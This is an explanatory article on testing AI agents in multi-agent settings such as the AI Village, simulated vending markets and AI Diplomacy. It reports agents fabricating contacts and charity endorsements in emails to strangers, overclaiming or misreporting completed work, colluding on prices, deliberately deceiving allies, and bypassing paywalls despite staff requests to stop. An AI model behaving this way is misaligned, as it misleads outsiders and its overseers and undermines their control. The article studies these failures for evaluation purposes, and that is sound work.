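# Testing AI models on planning, persuasion and coordination in open-ended multi-agent tasks

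## What these tests measure and the settings they use

Multi-agent tests of language models place several AI systems in one shared setting, give them a task, and record what they do and how they treat one another. The setting can be the live internet, a simulated market, a board game or a computer-generated wilderness. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes an industry that has turned from single AI agents to teams of them, hoping they will delegate to one another, review one another's work and negotiate with other agent systems. Testing one model on a fixed list of questions gives little evidence of whether agents can do these things. The abilities of most interest are planning, persuasion and coordination, which are hard to tell apart when several agents act at once.

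The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives each of its agents a computer, internet access and a place in a common chat, and sets the group a goal to work on for weeks. One early goal, in the spring of 2025, was to organise an event for human guests. During the work, OpenAI's model o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. Every other agent came to treat the list as real, and the group lost more than eight hours. The event still took place, with 23 people in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

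The guest count doesn't show who planned, who persuaded or whether the group coordinated. o3 persuaded the other agents, in that it changed what they believed, but perhaps without meaning to. According to the AI Village team, o3 habitually made up placeholder data and then forgot that the data was fake. The agents agreed closely, but on something false, and their joint result got worse. Judging whether any of them planned requires looking at what each agent wrote and did hour by hour.

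### The parts of a test

A language model becomes an *agent* when software lets it choose actions repeatedly, using tools and some form of memory. The software that gives one model its prompts, tools and memory is its *scaffold*. The *harness* is the software that runs the whole test. It shows agents the situation, passes their messages, enforces the rules and records results. A *run* is one play of a task from start to finish, and its *transcript* is the record of messages, actions and any visible reasoning. These terms vary between authors. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a trial and a scaffold an agent harness, so readers of published tests have to check which harness the author means.

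Any score reflects both the model and its scaffold, as Anthropic points out. The AI Village's scaffold makes most agents click through ordinary web pages, and the Village team concedes that an agent able to send email through a direct connection might struggle with Gmail's buttons. xAI's Grok 4 had to leave the Village in 2025 because it could not work out the format for calling tools, which is poor evidence about its ability to plan.

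The transcript also differs from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an AI travel agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. This difference matters more when several agents work together, since the others may act on the claim before anyone checks it.

*Validity* is whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. In a Village contest to sell merchandise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking, so its revenue mainly reflected its mouse control rather than its ability to sell. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) makes the same criticism of automated tests, where a capable agent can fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or a rate limit.

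*Reproducibility* is whether someone else who repeats the test gets a similar result. Agents make different choices from run to run even under identical conditions, so careful evaluators average over several runs and report a *confidence interval*. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true average. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports such intervals for ALEM, a survival world in which three agents must work together. On the hardest setting, a team of Google's Gemma 4 26B models earned 9.5% of the available coordination reward, with an interval from 7.7 to 11.3. The larger Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8%, with an interval from 6.9 to 10.9. These intervals overlap too much to rank one model above the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 4.2%, and its interval, from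 2.0 to 6.6, lies below both. These intervals account only for random variation and don't show whether the score measures the right thing.

### Three abilities, defined by what an observer can see

*Planning* means ordering actions towards a distant goal and revising that order as circumstances change. Written plans are the easiest evidence of it to find. Tessera and colleagues used a second model to label the private notes agents kept during play. They found an ordered plan in 68.7% of the entries by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a contingency plan (what to do if the first plan fails) in 17.9%.

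Written plans can mislead evaluators, though. Kozobarich recounts that when the Village gave its agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks, they turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide scheme within five minutes, with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a launch across 24 time zones. The agents produced a great deal of planning text, but the scheme grew too large and collapsed. An evaluator should also check whether agents act on their plans and change them after a setback.

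*Persuasion* is changing another's belief or choice through messages. The definition doesn't require truth or intent, so the phantom contact list counts. Measuring persuasion requires recording the target's position before and after the message. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in Diplomacy, a board game where players make and break alliances, and had each agent record how it regarded every other player on a scale from enemy to ally. It counted an attempt as successful if the target moved off "enemy" after a round of messages. This measures a change in recorded attitude, which the target's later moves may not match. A change after a message is also weak evidence of persuasion unless the evaluator knows how often targets change without one.

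*Coordination* means fitting one's actions to those of others to improve joint results. It can fail even when persuasion succeeds, as in a July 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models run businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, according to a TechCrunch account excerpted by the blogger Reece (2026). The others agreed, but Sol then undercut them both by lowering its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin.

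Sol's messages changed its rivals' choices, but the three sellers' joint price floor collapsed immediately. If it had held, the sellers would have coordinated at their customers' expense. Anyone reporting a coordination score therefore needs to say whose joint result it measures.

A multi-agent test also needs a *single-agent baseline*, the same task given to one agent alone. The AI Village team tried this with a few of its goals and found that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. These few experiments are not conclusive, but they are a good reason not to assume that a group's achievements come from teamwork.

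### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers use "open-ended" in two quite different senses. Tessera and colleagues use it for a large but finite set of goals that a program generates. Their test, ALEM, creates a new world for each episode, with new places where agents must cooperate. Because the possible achievements are finite, the researchers know the maximum reward and can report scores as a percentage of it. The 13 language models they tested averaged about 6%.

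In the other sense, an open-ended task is a real-world goal with no complete rule for success. Kapoor and colleagues asked a single agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Apple approved the app, so the agent succeeded by the main criterion. But the app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent put an invented phone number on Apple's review form. Anyone can check whether the app was published, but judging how well the agent did the job takes an expert with time to read the transcript.

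The agents face the same uncertainty, so their own reports of success cannot serve as the score. Kozobarich observes that without a scoreboard, agents choose their own signs of completion, often the wrong ones. During an anti-poverty campaign, Village agents received a polite, probably automated refusal from the charity Heifer International and took it as an endorsement of their benefits checker. By the end, they were telling prospective users that Heifer's teams relied on the tool.

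Many tests fall in between, letting agents choose their actions freely but scoring them by a fixed rule. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the one-agent version of the vending test, the score is the money in the bank after a simulated year, which has no known maximum. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranking in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 over five runs, about a quarter of that estimate. The estimate doesn't affect the ranking, but the claim that models remain far below people depends on it.

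### Four settings

| Setting and example | Objective score? | Do interests conflict? | Cost | Repeatability | Can it affect outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live real-world goals (AI Village) | Partial: money raised, guests, subscribers | Usually not, though some goals are contests | About $50,000 a year for the Village; about $1,000 for the one-agent app trial | Low: the internet changes and agents carry old memories | Yes |
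| Simulated markets (Vending-Bench Arena) | Yes: final bank balance | Yes, though agents may trade and make deals | 60–100 million output tokens for one model's simulated year, in the solo version | Medium: the rules stay fixed, results vary | No: customers and suppliers exist only in software |
| Games with negotiation or hidden roles (AI Diplomacy) | Yes: survival, territory and victory | Yes, with temporary alliances | About $1 a game with small models; $15–$250 to test one model over 20 games | Medium: the rules stay fixed, results vary widely | No |
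| Generated survival worlds (ALEM) | Yes: share of the maximum reward | Mostly not | Depends on the model; fees held commercial models to 10 runs per difficulty, against 20 for open ones | High: the same seed number recreates the same world, though agents' choices still vary | No |

The costs are reported in different units, so comparing them takes care. Kapoor and colleagues, who supply both figures for live goals, spent only $25 of their $1,000 on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on an agent that kept checking Apple's review queue for ten days, a wait that a simulation can skip. The range for Diplomacy from Duffy and colleagues works out at between 75 cents and $12.50 a game, depending on the model. Andon Labs gives a token count for the vending simulation. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the output of one simulated year would cost $600 to $1,000.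 An *arena*, a setting in which several agents act on one another and the evaluator compares them by the results, would cost more because it needs several models at once. None of these sums includes the time people take to read transcripts.

Budgets usually give the last column too little weight. While promoting their poverty tool and a web game in late 2025, Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained fabricated claims about partnerships with charities or the game's adoption. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. The AI Village team then told its agents not to send unsolicited messages to strangers. No one outside the Village had agreed to take part in the test, and an evaluator who chooses a live goal becomes responsible for the outsiders it affects.

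### Which setting suits which question

A live goal can show whether agents are able to do a task at all, since one success is enough, and it can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. It is a bad way to rank models. Kapoor and colleagues warn that with so few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. The AI Village also keeps only one continuing copy of each model, so an observer cannot separate a model's habits from the effects of what that copy remembers. For both reasons, the AI Village team's remark that Claude agents led on nearly every goal in 2025 deserves less weight.

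Simulated markets are better for testing whether a model can keep a plan going for months while rivals react. The final balance is easy to compare but harder to interpret, because it depends on sourcing, haggling, pricing and steady record-keeping. In an arena, it also depends on how strong the competitors are.

Negotiation games suit tests of persuasion because the harness can store each target's position before and after a message. If the game has hidden roles, evaluators can also check agents' beliefs against the true roles. The Village's agents once played a game in which anyone who secretly rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in shared code. Kozobarich describes how DeepSeek took the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a secret egg message and the group then voted GPT-5 out, although the code contained no such reference. An evaluator with a record of the die rolls can mark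 every such accusation right or wrong, which is seldom possible with a belief about the real world.

A generated world is the natural choice when a team does badly and the evaluator suspects its teamwork rather than its members' skill, because a designer can score the two separately. However, such a world does not closely resemble any job people would give an agent, and Tessera and colleagues caution that findings from their single environment may not transfer to others.

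Evaluators can combine designs, using an open run to suggest an explanation and a second run with one thing changed to begin to test it. In an AI Village contest to play the most games in a week, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. The AI Village team then repeated the goal with no information sharing in the chat, and the agents stuck with whichever game they had landed on first.

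## Setting agents a real-world goal: the AI Village

The AI Village opened on 1 April 2025 with four agents that worked for two hours each weekday. Sage, the non-profit behind AI Digest, built two of them on OpenAI models (GPT-4o and o1) and two on Anthropic models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet), according to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*. By mid-2026, Kozobarich counted 27 agents running eight hours a day. The AI Village team put computing and infrastructure costs at that time at about $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, more than twice the annual figure that Kapoor and colleagues gave.

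Staff give each new agent a Linux computer with full internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a GitHub account for storing code. A staff member then posts a goal in the group chat and adds a reminder of it to every agent's standing instructions. Most goals last one to four weeks, though the first two each lasted more than a month.

### The turn loop

An agent does nothing between turns. To start a turn, the harness sends the model a prompt containing the standing instructions, the agent's own memory file and the latest events, including other agents' chat messages, the agent's recent actions and the reasoning it wrote before taking them. The model replies with one tool call, such as a click at given coordinates, a line of typing or a chat message. The Village's server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and puts it into the next prompt. Because the chat goes into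 every agent's prompt, a claim one agent posts soon reaches all the others in the room.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so after every 40 actions the harness prompts the agent to consolidate, which means writing down everything it chooses to keep. The harness adds this note to the memory file and starts a new session without the rest of the old session's text. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The file carries over from one goal to the next, so an agent may act on a conclusion it reached months earlier.

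### What agents lose when they rewrite their memory

Memory loss is easiest to spot when an agent simply forgets something. The AI Village team says that an agent sometimes drops its Twitter account from its notes and never tweets again.

Keeping a note but losing the reasons for it is worse. In the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on social media sites for AIs were having circular conversations with themselves, and it listed some threads to avoid. When it compressed its memory, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) traces the change using the memory file from before the rewrite. Tekofsky works on the Village and had access to that file.

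Kozobarich describes a case that was harder to correct, in which the agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. Their logs recorded a day of searching, which they treated as evidence that the document existed. One agent later described the episode in a history of the Village as the moment when the group chose to trust its own experience over what the authorities told it.

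The agents can query old chat through a search tool that has another model read the transcript for the relevant dates and answer. Kozobarich finds that they make little use of their records and rediscover lessons they had already written up. Anyone who runs agents for weeks should save every version of the memory file, since the final version may not show where a strange belief came from.

### The organisers' choices and their effects

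At first, any viewer could write in the chat. Viewers helped agents when they got stuck, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. The AI Village team closed the chat to viewers once newer models could manage alone. The team dates this to midway through the merchandise contest of June and July 2025 in one account and to August in another. After that, the agents' strategies were more clearly their own, but they no longer had viewers' help and had lost some of their audience.

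The team rarely retires an agent, but it removed o3, which had repeatedly spread invented information for months. The removal probably made the Village work better, but it also makes the group's progress harder to interpret, because a group that loses its most disruptive member will look better at teamwork even if none of the remaining models has improved.

In 2026 the team usually split the agents between two chat rooms. One, called #best, has the strongest model from each leading developer, and the other has the rest, so that weaker agents can't distract the strongest. The separation is loose, and AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the second room, followed the first through the history search and deleted spam from the first room's website. Claude models write AI Digest's accounts of individual goals, with a warning that they might contain inaccuracies,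 so details like this one need checking against the transcript.

Staff try to intervene little. When the Village ran for 20 hours a week, they typically started a goal with one message and sent one to four more during the week. They wrote to fix technical faults, to explain something they had forgotten to mention, or sometimes to redirect agents that had strayed far from the goal.

A few such messages can still change the outcome. In mid-2026 the team asked five agents to fine-tune a leader for themselves by training an existing model further on examples they chose. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* recounts that they first picked a model too small to navigate the Village, and switched after staff suggested the most capable one available. In June, agents with the goal of being impressive ran millions of arithmetic loops to raise their score, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global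 suffering as much as you can!* (2026). After a staff member intervened, they turned to completing old text adventure games.

Automatic messages are also interventions. The Village added a nudge for idle agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed it repeatedly after quitting 80 minutes early. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that staff switched the nudge off in August 2026, after it had wrongly prompted agents that were waiting on purpose dozens of times.

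Sometimes the agents choose their own goals, which tests what they pursue when nobody directs them. In October 2025 they made art, news digests and a bot that fetched pictures from NASA. In December they started by cataloguing supposed computer bugs, until a staff member reminded them that most were their own mistakes, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). A month later they elected DeepSeek-V3.2 to set the week's goal, after a three-way tie and a runoff. These weeks have no agreed measure of success, so they are weak evidence of ability.

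To check whether its scaffold was holding the models back, the team also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. It noticed no major difference over four months. This was an impression, not a scored comparison, but the team would probably have noticed a large handicap.

### Results from April to December 2025

The team set 16 goals for 19 models in those nine months. The table gives the best-known results, from the AI Village team and AI Digest.

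| Goal | Result | What to know before citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | $1,984 in 38 days | Humans took part in the chat, and viewers were the main donors |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people | 23 guests | Humans took part in the chat |
| Run competing merchandise stores | About $200 in sales; Claude Opus 4 won with $126 profit | The chat closed to humans partway through |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | 39 participants | The agents needed 126, and the design had no control condition |
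| Write a Substack newsletter | 98 subscribers in a week for Claude Opus 4.5 | Village viewers often made up the audience |
| Play a chess tournament | A few checkmates | All came from agents using the chess program Stockfish |

The agents' experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it drew 39 responses but failed, because the agents had never built the different versions that participants were supposed to compare. They discovered this only after spending two weeks on planning and recruitment. Staff also had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

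The best evidence of progress within the year comes from old and new models working on the same goal at the same time. Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8, and it built 18 exhibits for an online museum while Sonnet built 8. These figures measure how fast the models worked, and they come from one copy of each model.

### The contact list that did not exist

o3's invented list of 93 contacts began as a gap in the group's data. The goal called for 100 guests, so the group needed people to invite, and o3 filled the gap with one of its usual placeholders. It also claimed to have a "personal alumni Slack", which it meant to search for more guests.

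Once o3 mentioned the list in the chat, the claim entered the other agents' prompts. They agreed with it, which the AI Village team attributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whoever it is talking to. Their agreement then made the claim look stronger. Kozobarich observes that when several Village agents agree on an interpretation, they start to treat their agreement as evidence, even if none of them has checked anything.

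The group worked two hours a day, so the time it lost came to about four days' work. According to *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by the person who proposed the project to Sage in 2024, the guests met in a public park because the agents also failed to book a venue in time. It is unclear whether four more days would have been enough to book one.

The agents might have stopped this early if whoever mentioned a resource had to post a link that another agent could open before anyone planned around it. In 2025, though, the agents shared real documents with the wrong permissions so often that one more file they couldn't open may not have seemed odd. A harness could check the link itself and, if it didn't open, mark the claim as unconfirmed in every agent's prompt.

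### From a charity's refusal to 300 emails

The false emails of late 2025 came about more slowly. On 20 October the team asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built their benefits checker in about three days, tried to promote it on Reddit, were blocked and switched to email. AI Digest reports that they contacted more than 50 charities and got no replies, though Kozobarich describes at least one, the refusal from Heifer International that the agents read as an endorsement.

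The agents then saved the endorsement to memory with a note to mention it in every later message. Each new session began from that note, and the agents went on to add invented figures to the claim, such as that more than 100 million possible beneficiaries had been checked and that screening time had been cut by 90%. For their next goal, making a popular daily puzzle game, they sent more than 120 further emails. The turn loop had no step for checking a claim against its source before an email went out. The AI Village team later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of intent to deceive.

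Truthful messages can be a burden too. Over the December holidays, the team asked the agents for "acts of kindness", and they sent thank-you emails to strangers, some of whom took them for spam. One email infuriated the software engineer Rob Pike. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recalled the incident when he criticised a later experiment in which an agent's mistakes took up the time of suppliers and police. He considers it unethical to take up people's time this way, and thinks a human operator should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects others.

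The Village has since moved towards Willison's position. An agent that wants to contact a stranger must submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the message if it offers that person substantial value. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

Staff review has stopped some bad messages and let others through. In autumn 2026, staff took three minutes to approve an email from Claude Opus 5.5 about duplicated rows in a researcher's results, and refused two requests from DeepSeek-V3.2 because the messages would be unwelcome. They also approved near-identical messages from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a dozen game developers. Contact with other AIs can also harm people. In the spring, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, which presumably has a human owner.

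For anyone planning a live test, these cases suggest several rules:

- Enforce approval in software. After a refusal, the Village instructs the agent not to send the message, which works only if the agent obeys. An email account that cannot send until a person releases the message is safer.
- Check every factual claim about a named person or organisation against its source before approving the message.
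- Count messages across the whole campaign and set a limit, because twelve reasonable requests can add up to spam.
- Extend the review to websites, products and accounts. In October 2026 a staff member had to order Gemini 3.5 Flash to remove merchandise that mocked a named academic.
- Have agents disclose that they are AIs. One correspondent told Opus 4.5 that its unprompted disclosure was the reason for answering at all.
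- Before agents recruit human subjects, have a person review the promises about payment, consent and ethics approval.
- Keep a way to cut off an agent's access at once. Staff repeatedly asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to stop getting around paywalls, and AI Digest found no reply from it in the record.
- If false messages do get out, write to the recipients and correct them.

### The agents design their own benchmark

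In July 2025 the team asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and then test themselves on it. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* reports that o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each drafted a framework, and that the three frameworks were nearly identical, even in name. Ten days later the agents had done little except edit documents. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, told them he would love to see them actually doing things.

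Opus 4 responded by building small web prototypes in about 25 minutes each. o3 spent about two weeks scrolling through old versions of the score sheet, trying to restore one deleted row, and was still scrolling when the goal ended. Many of the finished documents had broken sharing permissions, so other agents could not open them.

AI Digest puts the total at about 95 tasks and credits Opus 4 with completing more than 50. But according to the AI Village team's review of the year, Opus 4 claimed more than 50 and had done only a fraction of them. The Claude model that wrote AI Digest's account seems to have accepted the agent's claim. This is a serious problem for a benchmark, because the agents were setting, doing and marking the tasks. An evaluator could still use agents to suggest tasks, but someone other than the agents should write the pass criteria and inspect the results.

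### Individual goals, July to November 2026

The longest goal so far began on 6 July 2026, when staff gave each of 22 agents a separate goal to maximise. The team planned for it to last two to five weeks, but it ran for four months. Many of the results are just very large counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built 122,729 web pages about animal welfare, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 as its publisher, produced more than 4,600 poems. An instruction to maximise encourages this kind of output, and the counts don't show whether anybody read it.

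Claude Opus 5's total is more informative. In late July a human reassigned it from word puzzles to mathematics, and it finished with about 480 disproved conjectures, after retracting 15 others. A single valid counterexample disproves a conjecture, and other agents could rerun the programs that checked Opus 5's examples. But in October, four agents ran one of Opus 5's programs and found nothing wrong, while two agents that read the code found two defects. The total also doesn't measure how much the conjectures mattered to mathematicians.

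DeepSeek-V3.2's score for itself was much harder to trust. In September it reported posting seven comments to software maintainers and rated its progress at 98.2. Opus 4.8 found that none of the comments had appeared, because a command-line tool had been failing silently. DeepSeek's rating then fell to about 30.

The agents then received a joint goal on 11 November, which was to take a live census of the world's AI agents. AI Digest's page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, as it stood on 22 November, describes early signs of trouble with roles. Gemini approved one change after checking only three of its twelve items, and acted on a go-ahead that was addressed to someone else. Another agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ordered Gemini several times to stop.

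### What an existence proof can establish

The AI Village team calls the events of the Village "existence proofs", meaning concrete examples of what agents can do with a lot of autonomy. One example is enough to refute the claim that no agent can do something, but the evaluator first has to confirm, without relying on the agents' reports, that the event happened and that the agents did the part in question. Real guests came to the party in Dolores Park, but humans had been active in the chat while the agents prepared, so the party is an existence proof for agents with human helpers. It also doesn't prove that the task needs a group, since the team's few single-agent runs did about as well as the whole Village.

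A single success is compatible with almost any success rate, since even an agent that succeeds only once in twenty attempts on average could succeed on the only attempt it gets. Striking results also become more likely as the number of goals grows. If a behaviour has a 10% chance of appearing in each goal, and the goals are independent, it has about an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 16 goals. The Village is therefore useful for discovering rare behaviour, including harmful behaviour, but poorly suited to estimating how often it occurs.

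Failures also need careful interpretation. The phantom contact list shows that a group of agents can settle on a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to list a product in the merchandise contest, but it may still have been capable of doing so. It had filled its memory with notes about broken buttons, and the AI Village team wonders whether a fresh copy would have developed the same problem.

*My pitch for the AI Village* makes the bolder claim that the Village is a "qualitative benchmark" for tracking progress. The essay compares it to pictures that successive versions of Midjourney, an image generator, made from the same prompt. But a Village goal can't be repeated as exactly as a prompt, because the world the agents work in changes between attempts.

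The team has since repeated two of its goals. In spring 2026 the agents raised $510 for charity, about a quarter of the 2025 total, although Tekofsky considers them far more capable than their predecessors. She mainly blames a loss of interest among viewers, who could no longer join the chat and no longer found an AI fundraiser new. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. The rules protecting outsiders may have reduced donations too. Kozobarich, apparently describing the same fundraiser, notes that these rules kept the agents from writing to strangers, and that the agents put more work into proving the campaign honest than into reaching donors.

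In June 2026 the AI Village again set agents the goal of running an event, this time with a $1,000 budget and a week of help from Larissa Schiavo, an experienced organiser who signed the venue agreement and did the shopping. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, compared with 23 attendees the year before. During the event, Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was consolidating its memory, and Kimi K2.6 missed a cue for the same reason. The models, budget, venue and human help all differed from 2025, so the lower attendance is not evidence that agents had become worse at running events.

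One commenter on the essay objected that AI companies could use tests like the Village as a target for improving their models, and worried most about tests that are easy to repeat. The two repeated goals suggest that the Village would be a poor target for the same reason it is a poor measure.

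## Turning a negotiation game into a test: Diplomacy

A board game, unlike a goal in the AI Village, starts from the same position every time and ends with a result anyone can check. In Diplomacy, players also negotiate before every move, and the rules allow them to break their promises.

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling one of the great powers of Europe in 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first power to hold 18 of them wins. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three, and each power starts with one army or fleet per centre. Every turn begins with negotiation through private or public messages. The players then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet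 can also carry an army across the sea.

Diplomacy uses no dice. Each unit has a strength of one, and each supporting unit adds one, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. A power with three units and several neighbours can rarely gather enough force in one place by itself. It needs a neighbour to support its attack, or at least to leave its border alone while its units are elsewhere. Secret orders make this risky, since a player must act on an ally's promise before finding out whether the ally will keep it.

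Meta's Cicero, a system trained specifically for Diplomacy, had already ranked in the top 10% of human players who had played more than one game, according to Meta AI's *AI Gameplay*. AI Diplomacy was designed to test general-purpose chat models that had not been trained to play the game.

### The public games of June 2025

*AI Diplomacy*, an article by the AI researcher Alex Duffy in the technology newsletter Every, launched the project in June 2025 alongside a live stream. Eighteen models took part, seven to a game, and each could send up to five messages in a negotiation phase. Duffy wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. According to the article's subtitle, the most successful models lied, deceived and betrayed.

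Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) describes a game in which OpenAI's o3, playing Italy, told different players different stories for more than 40 game years. It assured Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while it worked towards Germany's downfall. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports that o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". o3 also persuaded a Claude model to abandon its alliance with Gemini by offering a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. The Claude models mostly sought peace, even when it meant losing. The makers' launch note on Product Hunt, *AI Diplomacy*, describes Claude Opus 4 as the model that would not betray anyone.

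The diary provides unusually good evidence of deception. A broken promise could result from a change of mind or a misread map, but a diary entry about misleading an ally on purpose rules out most innocent explanations.

The evidence that each model has a consistent personality is much weaker. Firstpost reports 15 games, while Every reports dozens. Firstpost calls o3 the overwhelming winner and credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one win. Fifteen games have 105 seats, or about six per model, and the models faced different rivals from different starting positions. Every reports that DeepSeek's R1 changed personality depending on which country it played. With so few games, an observer can't tell whether a model is treacherous or was given a country for which treachery is an effective strategy.

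The most quoted line from the launch was R1's threat that a rival's fleet would "burn in the Black Sea tonight". According to Every, this aggression was unprompted. Nobody dictated the threat, but the standard instructions in the later research version include "Expand aggressively". If the public games used similar wording, R1 had some encouragement to be aggressive.

Lying is a legitimate move in Diplomacy, and human players expect it, so o3's games are little evidence of whether it would deceive a user who had asked for honest help. They do show that it could keep up a deception over a long contest when deception helped it win. Claude's record is ambiguous too, because a model that never betrays anyone may be unwilling to do so or may fail to notice the opportunity. An evaluator could help separate these explanations by checking the diaries for entries in which the model considered a betrayal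 and rejected it.

### How the harness plays a turn

The first version of AI Diplomacy barely worked, according to *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025). Duffy's team gave the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Games froze in mid-move, and agents took random actions that often broke the rules. Sam Paech, a collaborator, then asked whether a person could play from the same text. A person clearly couldn't, so the team rewrote the board as plain summaries of who held what, which territories connected and which moves mattered.

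Duffy and colleagues turned this into a research harness, which they described in August 2025 and published in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026. A turn in it runs roughly as follows:

1. The harness describes the surroundings of each unit in words. For an Italian army in Venice, the text mentions the Austrian fleet next door in Trieste and gives the route to the nearest supply centres that Italy doesn't hold.
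2. The agents negotiate, usually for three rounds. In each round, they all write their messages at once.
3. Each agent summarises the talks for its private diary. It states which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out, and it labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally.
4. The harness lists legal orders, and the agent chooses one for each unit.
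5. If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or sends an unusable reply, the harness tries again. If that fails too, it orders the unit to hold or, during negotiation, sends no message.

Several of these conveniences affect what the test measures. The list of legal orders covers an agent's moves and its support for its own units, but not its support for other powers' units. Agents are told in the prompt to work those out from the map. Alliances depend on these orders, so an agent that fails to support its ally may only have misread the map. Similarly, the default hold makes a slow or garbled reply look like cautious play. An evaluator who counts holds should separate the ones a model chose from the ones the harness supplied.

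Each agent labels its own relationships, and two powers often label the same relationship differently. In over 40% of its relationships, GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it. Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite about as often, for example by calling a power an ally when that power had only called it friendly.

Even though the models were given the list of legal orders, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, depending on the model. For most models, the number of rejected orders per turn rose as they acquired more units, though it barely changed for o3 and o3-pro. A model that plans well and wins territory therefore has more orders to write, and its result depends partly on how accurately it writes them in the game's notation.

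### Counting broken promises

The harness also let Duffy and colleagues study honesty more systematically than the public games had. They used GPT-4o to identify promises in a model's messages and judge whether its next orders kept them. They tested four models this way, over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%.

Whether a promise was broken depended more on the type of promise than on the model. All four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another power's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models take strategic disadvantage into account and break the promises that would restrict them most.

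An honest but clumsy agent would produce much the same pattern, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. An agent that promises support has to write a correct order that doesn't appear on its list, whereas it can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. The diary could settle many of these cases, because it records whether the agent meant to keep its promise.

The judging is also fairly rough. On a sample of 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since all three judges were the same model, they may make the same mistakes, which this check can't detect.

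### One country and one kind of opponent

In a game among seven different models, the result depends on which models play neighboring countries. Duffy and colleagues removed most of this variation for their ranking. The tested model always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, played the other countries. Each model played 20 games, which ended by the game year 1925. The cost ranged from $15 for Mistral-Small to $250 for o3.

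The fixed design makes models easier to compare, but it measures only how well a model plays France against the same weak opponent. A model may behave quite differently against stronger opponents. In one game, Kimi K2 played France and ordered Devstral-Small's Italy to pull back its armies. Italy complied fully, but France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908. In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia. It gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although its position was defensible, and Russia eliminated it by the autumn of 1905. As it was being eliminated, Kimi K2 gave Russia intelligence about Italy.

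Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that Kimi K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. The two games can't establish that, because the country and the military position changed along with the opponent. But they are a good reason to test a model against a second kind of opponent before describing it as ruthless or meek.

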